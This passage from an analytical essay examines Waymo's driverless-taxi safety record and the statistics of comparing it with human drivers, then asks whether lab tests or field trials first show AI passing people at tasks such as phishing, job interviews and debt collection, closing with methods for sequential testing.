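| Result in 16 emergencies | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system avoided 1.2 times as many simulated collisions as the human benchmark, but their outcomes differed in only two of the 16 emergencies. If they were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that Waymo's system did better in both of those emergencies.

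The injury estimates are stronger evidence. In six emergencies at least one of the two crashed, and the estimated risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's system in all six, mainly because it reacted sooner. If the two were equally good drivers, that would happen about one time in 64. However, all six involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they show an advantage in only one kind of emergency. Both avoided the collision in the other ten. Waymo (2022) therefore somewhat overstated the result when it announced that its system "consistently exceeded that high benchmark".

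All four researchers worked for Waymo, and they chose the scenarios. They started with every fatal crash in one city over ten years, which left them little room to pick favourable ones. But Waymo already operated in that city, and the final 16 cases depended on how its system drove. The NIEON model also took over at the speed and position that Waymo's system had reached, so it benefited from Waymo's caution. The test therefore compares only how each driver reacts in an emergency, not how often each would get into one.

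A newer model called ReD, which Waymo developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, could correct this. According to Waymo (2026), ReD can also anticipate danger before an emergency begins, and it doesn't need a person to mark when each danger appears. Waymo has made the research code available to other researchers, but its announcement gives no score for its driving system against ReD.

### The road record from 7 million to 271 million miles

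Waymo's taxis caused no reported injuries in their first million miles without a human driver (Victor, Kusano and colleagues, *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) is the first peer-reviewed comparison with police crash records and covers 7.14 million miles, through October 2023. It found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

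At these rates, Waymo's cars would have had about four crashes where human drivers would have had 20. R is about 5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18, so Waymo's system had already passed the average driver on this outcome. Waymo (2023) first announced an 85% reduction in injury crashes, and the journal version lowered it to 80%, a difference of one crash out of the 20 expected.

Later updates cover far more miles. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rate is than that of human drivers. The 2024 figure comes from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* and covers only Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo had 13 airbag crashes compared with 78 expected. The other figures come from Waymo's updates, including one in June 2026 and the newest, announced in September 2026.

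| Data through | Driverless miles | Any injury | Any airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 80% | – | – |
| December 2024 | 44 million | – | 83% | – |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's safety page shows confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but we can calculate them from the number of crashes that the published reductions imply. We use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human crash rate as exact.

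| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 19 | 6.6 to 94 |

The last row is the least certain. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get one in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

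Waymo's lead also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. The figures include crashes regardless of fault and don't separate out those where Waymo's car was hit from behind, which a driver can do little to prevent. The comparison with NIEON excluded such crashes.

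### How the choice of human rate changes the result

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate by dividing the police-reported crashes in state records by the miles people drove in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's taxis use, which excludes freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also add an estimate of those not reported to the police.

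The allowance for unreported crashes makes a large difference. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the reported rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by 47%. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, R would fall from 5.6 to 3.8, and the reduction would be 74%.

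Waymo claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, because its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. Without the correction for under-reporting, the difference would be only about 510 crashes. The 32% used in that correction is a national estimate that may not fit these five cities, so "at least" is too strong. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious crashes, though it thinks human drivers probably under-report these crashes more than Waymo does. If so, those two comparisons understate Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

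Human crash rates also vary by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

The human rate used as the baseline also changes. It fell from 3.91 in Waymo's figures through March 2026 to 3.77 three months later. Changes in how Waymo's miles were divided among the cities would alone have raised it to 3.96, so the rates within cities must have fallen by about 5% overall. Waymo's taxis may have moved into safer neighbourhoods, or the researchers may have updated the human data.

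A simpler mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often as they do if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

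Very minor crashes are hard to compare because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers seldom report small bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle crashes, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo (2025) narrowed its main safety page to crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, which it considers more relevant to safety. This is reasonable, but it also removed a less flattering result from the page. In the 7.1-million-mile comparison, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo still includes these crashes in its data downloads.

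Insurance claims avoid the problem of missing police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims with those for human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with only people driving newer cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer. For injury claims, that lowers R from 12.5 to 10, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of Waymo's lead.

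### Why deaths require so many miles

If crashes occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, Waymo's first million miles without a reported injury gave an upper bound of 3 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate in the first comparison was 2.80, slightly below that bound, so a record with no reported injuries was not quite enough to show that the system was better than human drivers.

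The rule also gives reason for caution about reductions of 100%. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its taxis had driven 8.6 million miles without one. The upper bound on their serious-crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Average drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and none about 15% of the time.

Deaths are much rarer. The US rate was 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, showing that a system's rate is below 1.09 takes about 275 million miles without a death (3/1.09 × 100 million). That rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, and the two-sided interval used to define a crossing would require about 340 million miles.

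A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, because a system can be much safer than people without being perfect. The last column of this table shows how far a system with half the human death rate must drive to have about an 80% chance of proving it is safer.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed if the system halves the rate |
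|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5.3 million |
| Any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 12 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 95 million |
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | 1.8 billion |

At Waymo's 2026 pace of roughly 4 million miles a week, it would take nine days to detect a halving of injury crashes and almost nine years to detect a halving of deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives the greater mileage needed to measure rarer crashes as a reason to track minor collisions, and adds that larger differences can be detected in fewer miles.

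Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report a separate result on deaths. Its 271 million miles are close to the threshold of 275 million, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not say how many of its three serious crashes were fatal. The national death rate includes freeways and rural roads, so a fair comparison needs a local rate.

### Updates, cities and vehicles

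Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware, so it doesn't describe any single system. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. A large total can also hide a bad update. If a new version had doubled the injury crash rate over the last 10 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

Subtracting one update from the next gives a better view of recent versions. The totals imply 27 more injury crashes over about 51 million miles between March and June 2026. That is 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March, but the expected number of human crashes per mile was also lower for the added miles. R for the quarter was about 6.0, with an interval from 4.1 to 9.0, so it was not clearly different from the earlier 5.5. The subtraction assumes that Waymo did not revise its older data between the updates.

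Simulations are more useful than the road record for judging a new version, because Waymo can run the same emergencies on each one. Waymo says it assesses every new version before release. By July 2026 it was testing its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The earlier road record can't show how safe the system will be in that vehicle.

Waymo also decides where its taxis drive. Analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The five cities have little snow, and the crash comparison excludes freeways. The human crash rate comes from similar roads in the same places, which makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how the taxis would perform on a rural highway in winter. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its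 taxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, the comparison understates how much safer they are than human drivers.

Some of Waymo's cars travel empty between rides, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This can't explain Waymo's whole lead over human drivers, because the injury figures also count people outside the car, and airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, were lower by the same 82%.

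### Independent checks

Waymo's researchers produced most of this evidence, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes to NHTSA, and anyone can download the crash lists, mileage and human crash rates behind the comparisons.

The insurance studies are only partly independent. The claims come from a different source than the police reports, and an insurer has money at stake in measuring risk correctly. But three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's first study also worked on Waymo's crash papers. That study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

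*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, so it doesn't rely on a company's mileage. If driverless cars reduce intersection crashes more than crashes in general, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The results agree with *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an analysis of 56.7 million miles in which intersection crashes fell the most. The method can't show whether the overall crash rate is lower, so it supports the pattern in Waymo's results but can't confirm the 82% figure.

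*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless taxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, who do similar work on similar streets. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than these drivers over about one million miles, but the cars of Cruise, another driverless taxi company, had a much higher one. Waymo's record therefore does not show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

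### Which measurement came first

The simulation gave the first sign, in September 2022, that Waymo's system was better than people. The first comparison with human crash rates came 15 months later and was much stronger evidence, because its whole interval for R was above 1. R was already about 5 by then, so the system may have passed the average driver well before there were enough miles of driving data to show it.

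Waymo's crash rates on the road confirmed the direction of the simulated result. A lower crash rate can come from reacting better in an emergency, getting into fewer emergencies, or both, but the simulation tested only the cars' emergency reactions against a human standard.

The simulation also used fatal crashes, but the road record still can't show whether Waymo's system causes fewer deaths. The closest evidence is the three serious or fatal crashes, where 58 were expected. If later data show fewer deaths, the simulation will have indicated this at least four years earlier.

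## Which signal comes first, and how far each can be trusted

Which kind of measurement comes first depends on the task. Lab tests gave the first sign that AI had passed people at driving and answering science questions, while field measurements gave the first sign for phishing emails and job interviews. The table dates each signal by when the test took place or its results came out. The last two rows come from randomised trials inside firms, described below.

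| Ability | First lab signal | First field signal | First visible effect in society | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | None; a 2024 experiment on 101 volunteers ended near a tie | March 2025, R = 1.24 | December 2025, when AI's share of reported phishing jumped from 4% to 56% | Low to moderate, and only for one company's red team |
| Writing promotional emails | None; an offline ranking pointed the wrong way | 2026, R about 1.04 on average and 1.45 for the best email | None measured | Moderate for the best of many, low for a typical email |
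| PhD-level science questions | September 2024, R = 1.11; clear in 2025 | None | None measured | High for the test, low for scientific work |
| Professional tasks with a clear brief | Between September and December 2025 | None with AI working alone | 2026, 30% more software releases by developers who adopted AI | Moderate |
| Whole freelance projects | Not by November 2026 | None | None measured | High that AI was still behind on this test |
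| Driving taxis in mapped cities | September 2022, 12 of 16 collisions avoided against 10 | December 2023, R about 5 | Too few cars to affect national crash totals | High for injuries, low for deaths |
| Interviewing job applicants | None | August 2025, R = 1.12 | None measured | High for job offers in one kind of work |
| Collecting overdue debts | None | 2021–2022, R = 0.61, so AI was behind | None measured | High that those AI callers were worse |

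AI can be better than people at a task without having a visible effect on society. Waymo has too few taxis for its fivefold lead over human drivers to show up in national crash totals. A visible effect can also mislead. The surge in AI-written phishing shows that criminals adopted AI, but not that more people fell for their emails.

### Where the delay comes from

A lab result needs a model, a test and someone to publish the score. OpenAI published o1's score on science questions on the day it announced the model. A field result takes longer:

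delay = time to adopt the AI + attempts needed / attempts per month + time for outcomes to appear + time to publish

Adoption can be the longest step. Criminals began using AI for phishing on a large scale in December 2025, 33 months after Hoxhunt's March 2023 test showed that ChatGPT could write a usable email. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. If this is right, faster progress in AI will widen the gap between lab and field signals, because models will improve sooner but firms will take just as long to adopt them.

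The number of attempts needed depends on how often people succeed and on the smallest lead worth detecting. If people succeed 10% of the time and the AI 11%, a trial needs about 14,700 attempts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A phishing platform that sends 70,000 emails in one round has more than enough. A recruiter who conducts 1,000 interviews a month in each arm would need 15 months. Collecting enough data can take years when the outcome is as rare as road deaths.

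Field data must also wait for outcomes, such as whether a new employee stays for a month. Publication adds more time, from about a month for Hoxhunt's phishing results to 15 months for a January 2025 fraud to enter the FBI's annual total. The newest AI caller in the debt-collection study entered service in June 2022, 33 months before the March 2025 version of the paper. Field evidence therefore often describes a system that its owner has already replaced.

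Despite these delays, a field signal can come first for three reasons. The simplest is that no good test exists. To score job interviews in a lab, evaluators would have to know which interviews reveal a good employee, and they can learn that only by hiring people and seeing how they do.

Some operators also run experiments as part of their normal business, so adding an AI arm takes little extra work. Hoxhunt already sent test emails to employees, and Meta already compared versions of its promotional emails.

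Live feedback can create the ability being measured. The system that beat a professional designer on Instagram had learned from nine rounds of audience clicks. A lab test of its image model before those rounds would have measured a weaker system.

### How well test scores predict field results

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to correlate its scores with results in real use, but few researchers do this. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

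The email test by Lee and colleagues is one of the few that let us calculate how well a score given in advance predicted results with customers. Their ranker scored 50 emails before any customer saw them. Being in the ranker's top 30 had a correlation of 0.23 with beating the average human email, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.10 for the top 20 and −0.14 for the top 10. With 50 emails, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction, so none of these figures clearly differs from zero.

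A weak correlation still has some use. If the true correlation were 0.2, the highest-scoring of 50 emails would be expected to perform about 0.45 standard deviations above average. That would help in choosing emails for a live test, which is how Lee and colleagues recommend using the ranker, but the correlation would be far too weak to settle whether AI writes better emails than people.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a more serious failure in medicine. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it internally, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

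Waymo's simulation did better, getting the direction right but not the size. The ratio was 1.2 in simulation and about 5 on the road. The two human standards differ, so there was no reason to expect the ratios to match.

The most important question here is whether a model's benchmark score predicts its success ratio in the field, and none of these studies answers it. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same models both ways. With only five models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. Even then it could be spurious, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so a benchmark and a field measurement would both rise with the release date even if they had nothing else in common. A stricter test would be whether the models that improved unusually fast on the benchmark also improved unusually fast in the field.

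Expert judgement is no substitute for either signal, because experts can underestimate or overestimate AI. Recruiters at the firm where Jabarian and Henkel ran their interview trial expected the AI to conduct worse interviews and to produce fewer offers and lower retention, but they were wrong about offers and retention. Software developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

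### Errors that more data won't fix

The main risk with a lab test is that it measures the wrong thing. The score doesn't show whether answering the test's questions well makes a model useful to a chemist. The score is usually easy to check, though, because other people can run the same questions on the same model. When Vals AI's score for o1 was four points below OpenAI's, anyone could see the disagreement.

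Field data, by contrast, record real events, such as a click, a crash or a job offer, but the comparison built on them can be wrong in ways that outsiders can't see. The human rate may have changed, as it did in Hoxhunt's two-year series. The data's owner may have compared the best of 40 AI attempts with the best of 10 human ones. The AI and the people may also have worked on different cases.

The interview trial shows how easily that last error arises. The firm assigned some applicants to a human or an AI interviewer and let another, randomly chosen group pick. In that group, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower language and analytical test scores than those who picked a human. If the firm had let everyone choose and then compared job offers, the AI would have interviewed the weaker candidates and looked like a worse interviewer than it was.

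Many owners of field data also profit from the result. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, Waymo sells rides and Meta sells advertising. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as Chief AI Economist at the partner firm after the interview study ended, which the paper discloses. Such interests are a reason to check a result more closely, and how much they should lower our confidence depends on how much of the evidence is open to checking. Waymo publishes its data, so a sceptic can recalculate R under other assumptions. Hoxhunt has published much less, so readers have to take its result largely on trust.

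A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Adding questions does not fix a test that measures the wrong skill, and the huge Taboola sample made a misleading lead for AI images look precise. Adding a second method with different weaknesses helps more than collecting ten times as much data with the first. The case for Waymo is strong partly because police reports and insurance claims agree even though they have different gaps.

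### When a quick outcome is enough

Clicks, offers and promises arrive sooner than sales, good employees and repaid loans. If every success has to pass through the quick outcome, the two ratios are related by a simple formula:

later R = quick R × (AI's conversion rate / human conversion rate)

The conversion rate is the share of quick successes that turn into later ones. A quick outcome correctly shows whether AI outperforms people only when this rate is about the same for both. Two randomised trials followed outcomes long enough to check this, and their results were opposite.

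Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which was recruiting for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The main comparison covers the 53,660 that it assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and revealed at the start that it was an AI.

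Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, so R is 1.12. The 95% interval is 1.06 to 1.18 if the two groups were equal in size, and slightly wider if one was three times as large as the other. These figures include the roughly 5% of applicants who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the 7% of cases in which the voice agent had technical trouble.

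Job offers alone could not rule out leniency by the recruiters, who knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores, mostly by moving them from low to medium. If the recruiters had just been lenient, the extra recruits should have been less likely to start work, left sooner or performed worse. But applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

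Dividing 1.17 by 1.18 gives 0.99, so people who started were about equally likely to last a month whether the AI or a human had interviewed them. The AI's advantage came earlier, because its interviews led to more offers and a larger share of the people who accepted an offer turned up for work. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (November 2026) that the lead in retention lasted for up to four months and that the two groups were equally productive. A firm that counted only offers in this trial would therefore have correctly concluded that the AI did better, but slightly underestimated its advantage.

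In the other trial, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the phone calls that a large Chinese consumer lender made to people who were late with a payment. One part of the study randomly split 147,424 cases, all from borrowers who were late for the second time, into two halves. An AI called the first half for the first four days of calling, and people took over after that. Only people called the other half. The AI callers followed scripts, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic.

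| Outcome | AI first | People only | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within 15 minutes of first answered call | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.07 |
| Paid within an hour | 8.4% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| Paid the same day | 27.3% | 44.8% | 0.61 |
| Share of debt recovered by day 5 after the due date | 38.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Share recovered by day 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.99 |
| Share recovered by day 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.99 |

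AI and human callers looked about equal in the first 15 minutes, but by the end of the day the human callers were far ahead. The gap then almost closed because human callers took over all the remaining cases on day 6. Someone who looked only at day 30 could wrongly conclude that the AI callers had been nearly as good. In a separate comparison of small debts just above and below the limit for permanent AI calling, the debts left to the AI were still about 5 percentage points behind after a year.

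A natural quick measure of a collection call is whether the borrower promises to pay. The AI got a promise in 44.2% of first answered calls, and human callers got one in 65.0%. Borrowers who promised the AI were also less likely to pay the same day (34.4%) than those who promised a person (53.9%). Among borrowers who made no promise, 21.7% paid after a call from the AI and 27.9% after a call from a person.

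Counting promises alone would have led the lender to underestimate how far the AI fell short of human callers. If borrowers had behaved the same after talking to the AI as after talking to a person, the AI's lower rate of promises would have given a same-day payment rate of 0.442 × 53.9% + 0.558 × 27.9%, or 39.4%, and R would have been 0.88. R was actually 0.61, so about two thirds of the gap came from what borrowers did after the call, whether or not they had promised to pay. Human callers could also count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. This should have made promises to human callers less likely to lead to same-day payment, but they were more likely to.

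Some of the harm appeared only months later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. But when a borrower's first call came from an inexperienced person or fell on a weekend, the early loss did not last. Choi and colleagues caution that even those calls worked much better than the AI's, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

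Upgrades to the AI callers had a similar effect. Between August and October 2021, a better version raised the share of debt recovered in the first five days by 3 percentage points. After people took over on day 6, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The better AI had collected the easier debts a little earlier and left harder ones for people to collect.

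The conditions were not quite equal, because people called each borrower 6.1 times on the first day of calling, while the AI called 4.8 times. Until April 2022, people also called borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often than the AI did in the days that followed. After the lender stopped all such calls in the first days, the gap through day 4 was 9.4 points, down from 13.3. The AI cost almost nothing per call. After subtracting callers' wages, Choi and colleagues found no significant difference after a year between what people and the AI earned for the lender in the average case, although people still earned slightly more when larger debts were given more weight.

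The trials' results may have differed because the interviewer used a large language model and the debt collectors did not. The task could also explain the difference, because applicants want to talk to an interviewer, while debtors would rather not hear from a collector and may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Only a trial of a current voice agent on debt collection could separate the two explanations.

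For regular monitoring, an operator can check once that quick successes lead to the final outcome at the same rate for AI and humans, then rely on the quick measure for a while. The operator should repeat the check whenever the AI changes substantially. Most of the advertising tests in which AI won on clicks or opens lack even the first check.

### A procedure for detecting a crossing

An operator who wants a date that outsiders will believe could proceed as follows.

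1. Fix the claim before collecting data: the AI version, the human group, the task, the outcome, the follow-up period and the value of R that would count as a crossing. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, registered their design and main questions five months before they reported results.
2. Assign each case to AI or human work by chance, in the same weeks and with the same information. A comparison of this year's AI with last year's staff would mix up their skill with everything else that changed.
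3. Keep a set of old human items and reuse them unchanged in every round.
4. Commission new human work for each round from several people, with the tools they would normally use. Otherwise the AI will eventually beat a baseline that no competent person would still produce.
5. Report the average attempt and the best attempt on each side, with the same number of attempts.
6. Publish both success rates, the number of cases and different items, the method of assignment and any results that went the other way.

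The old items show whether the audience has changed. Suppose a phishing platform gets these click rates in a hypothetical test.

| Emails | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old human emails, reused unchanged | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| New human emails | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| AI emails | 3.0% | 3.0% |

R rises from 0.75 to 1.11, although the AI's click rate is the same. The old emails lost a quarter of their clicks, which suggests that recipients became harder to fool. If the AI's skill had stayed constant, its click rate would have fallen to 2.25%, so its emails became 1.33 times as effective. If the human writers' skill had stayed constant, their new emails would have drawn 3.0%, but they drew 2.7%, so the writers became 10% less effective. Together, the two changes account for the rise in R, because 1.33/0.9 is 1.48, the same as 1.11/0.75. Hoxhunt's published figures don't allow this calculation.

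Old items become less effective, though, because people who remember an email from last year won't click on it again, and an invitation to a video call may look dated by next year. Either problem would make recipients seem more resistant than they are and exaggerate the AI's progress. The operator can reduce both problems by sending each old item only to people who have never received it, and by adding a few new items each year while the earlier ones are still in use.

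### Checking often without raising false alarms

Operators who monitor R will want to check it every week or month. If AI and people are equally good, 20 independent checks at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Half of false alarms favour people, so the chance of at least one in the AI's favour is about 40%. That is still far too high for a claim that might lead a firm to replace its staff.

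Repeated checks on a growing dataset are less likely to raise a false alarm than the same number of independent checks, because each includes the data from the one before. Twenty evenly spaced checks still have about a 25% chance of raising at least one. That chance keeps rising with further checks, and someone who never stops checking will eventually get a false alarm.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each would have to pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm just under 5%. But each check then needs almost twice as much data to detect the same lead.

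The O'Brien-Fleming method, common in medical trials, wastes less. It requires very strong evidence at first and less as data accumulate. With 20 checks, the gap between AI and people would have to exceed 9.5 standard errors at the first check, about 3.0 at the tenth and 2.1 at the last. The final threshold is close to the usual 1.96, so the operator loses little by checking early. But the operator has to decide the number of checks in advance.

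Another kind of sequential test works like a bet and allows any number of checks. Suppose a coin toss assigns each case to the AI or a person. If both are equally good, each success is equally likely to come from either. The operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the AI succeeds and by 0.8 whenever a person does. While AI and people are equal, the expected score stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If people are better, the chance is lower still. The operator can check the score after every success and declare that the AI has passed human performance if it reaches 40.

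If the true value of R is 1.5, this takes about 180 successes on average. A smaller lead takes more successes and requires smaller bets. For the 12% lead in the interview trial, it would take about 2,400 job offers with the best choice of bet, and the trial had about 5,000.

For each new model, the operator should start a new test with the score at 1, because a weaker predecessor's successes would hold the score down. The operator should also divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. An operator that expects to test ten models can allow each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm by raising the threshold from 40 to 400, which takes about 60% more data.

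A test that stops as soon as the result looks convincing also tends to stop on a lucky streak, so the R measured then will usually be too high. Another round with new cases gives a fairer estimate. These methods only guard against mistaking chance for progress, and none of them corrects for a moving baseline or a biased choice of cases.

### Acting before field evidence arrives

Governments and developers often have to decide what to do about a model when they have test scores but no field data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the case for acting on tests for chemical and biological weapons. That case is strongest for the worst outcomes, because the first field signal may be an attack. Such events are also rare, so field data take longest to collect for the harms where waiting is most dangerous.

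A simple rule captures this argument. Let C be the cost of a precaution, H the harm it would prevent, and p the chance that a worrying score reflects a real danger. The precaution is worth taking if

p > C / H

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of acting, a 1% chance of harm is enough, so even a benchmark with poor construct validity can justify action. If the harm would be only twice the cost, the chance has to exceed 50%, and few of the tests described here give that much confidence about real effects. If the only risk is that an advertisement turns out worse than expected, waiting a few weeks for field data does almost no harm.

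The opposing worry is that officials will mistake high test scores for real-world effects. On this view, p is often much lower than an impressive score suggests. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks, which most tests use, and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Precautions also have drawbacks that the rule can hide. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to driverless cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, as an example of how defending the status quo can block progress.

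The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning of its effects, including the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations on newer models. But they dispute how much weight an easily scored test deserves and how to respond. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence, and they expect very capable models to remain widely available whatever regulators do.

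Resilience makes it less important to know when AI passes human performance. A bank that delays suspicious payments protects its customers whether a person or an AI wrote the scam. But such defences take time to build, so someone still has to decide when to start. For a new kind of threat, a lab test may be the only evidence available. It is also unclear whether resilience could contain the worst cases, such as an engineered disease.

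Field evidence also has a drawback, because somebody has to use the system before there are any data. Waymo deals with this by moving in stages from simulation to drives with a specialist on board, and then to driverless taxis in a limited area. A developer can similarly give an AI model to a small group of customers, measure the results, and withdraw the model if the results are bad. But a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so the decision to publish them has to rest almost entirely on tests done beforehand.
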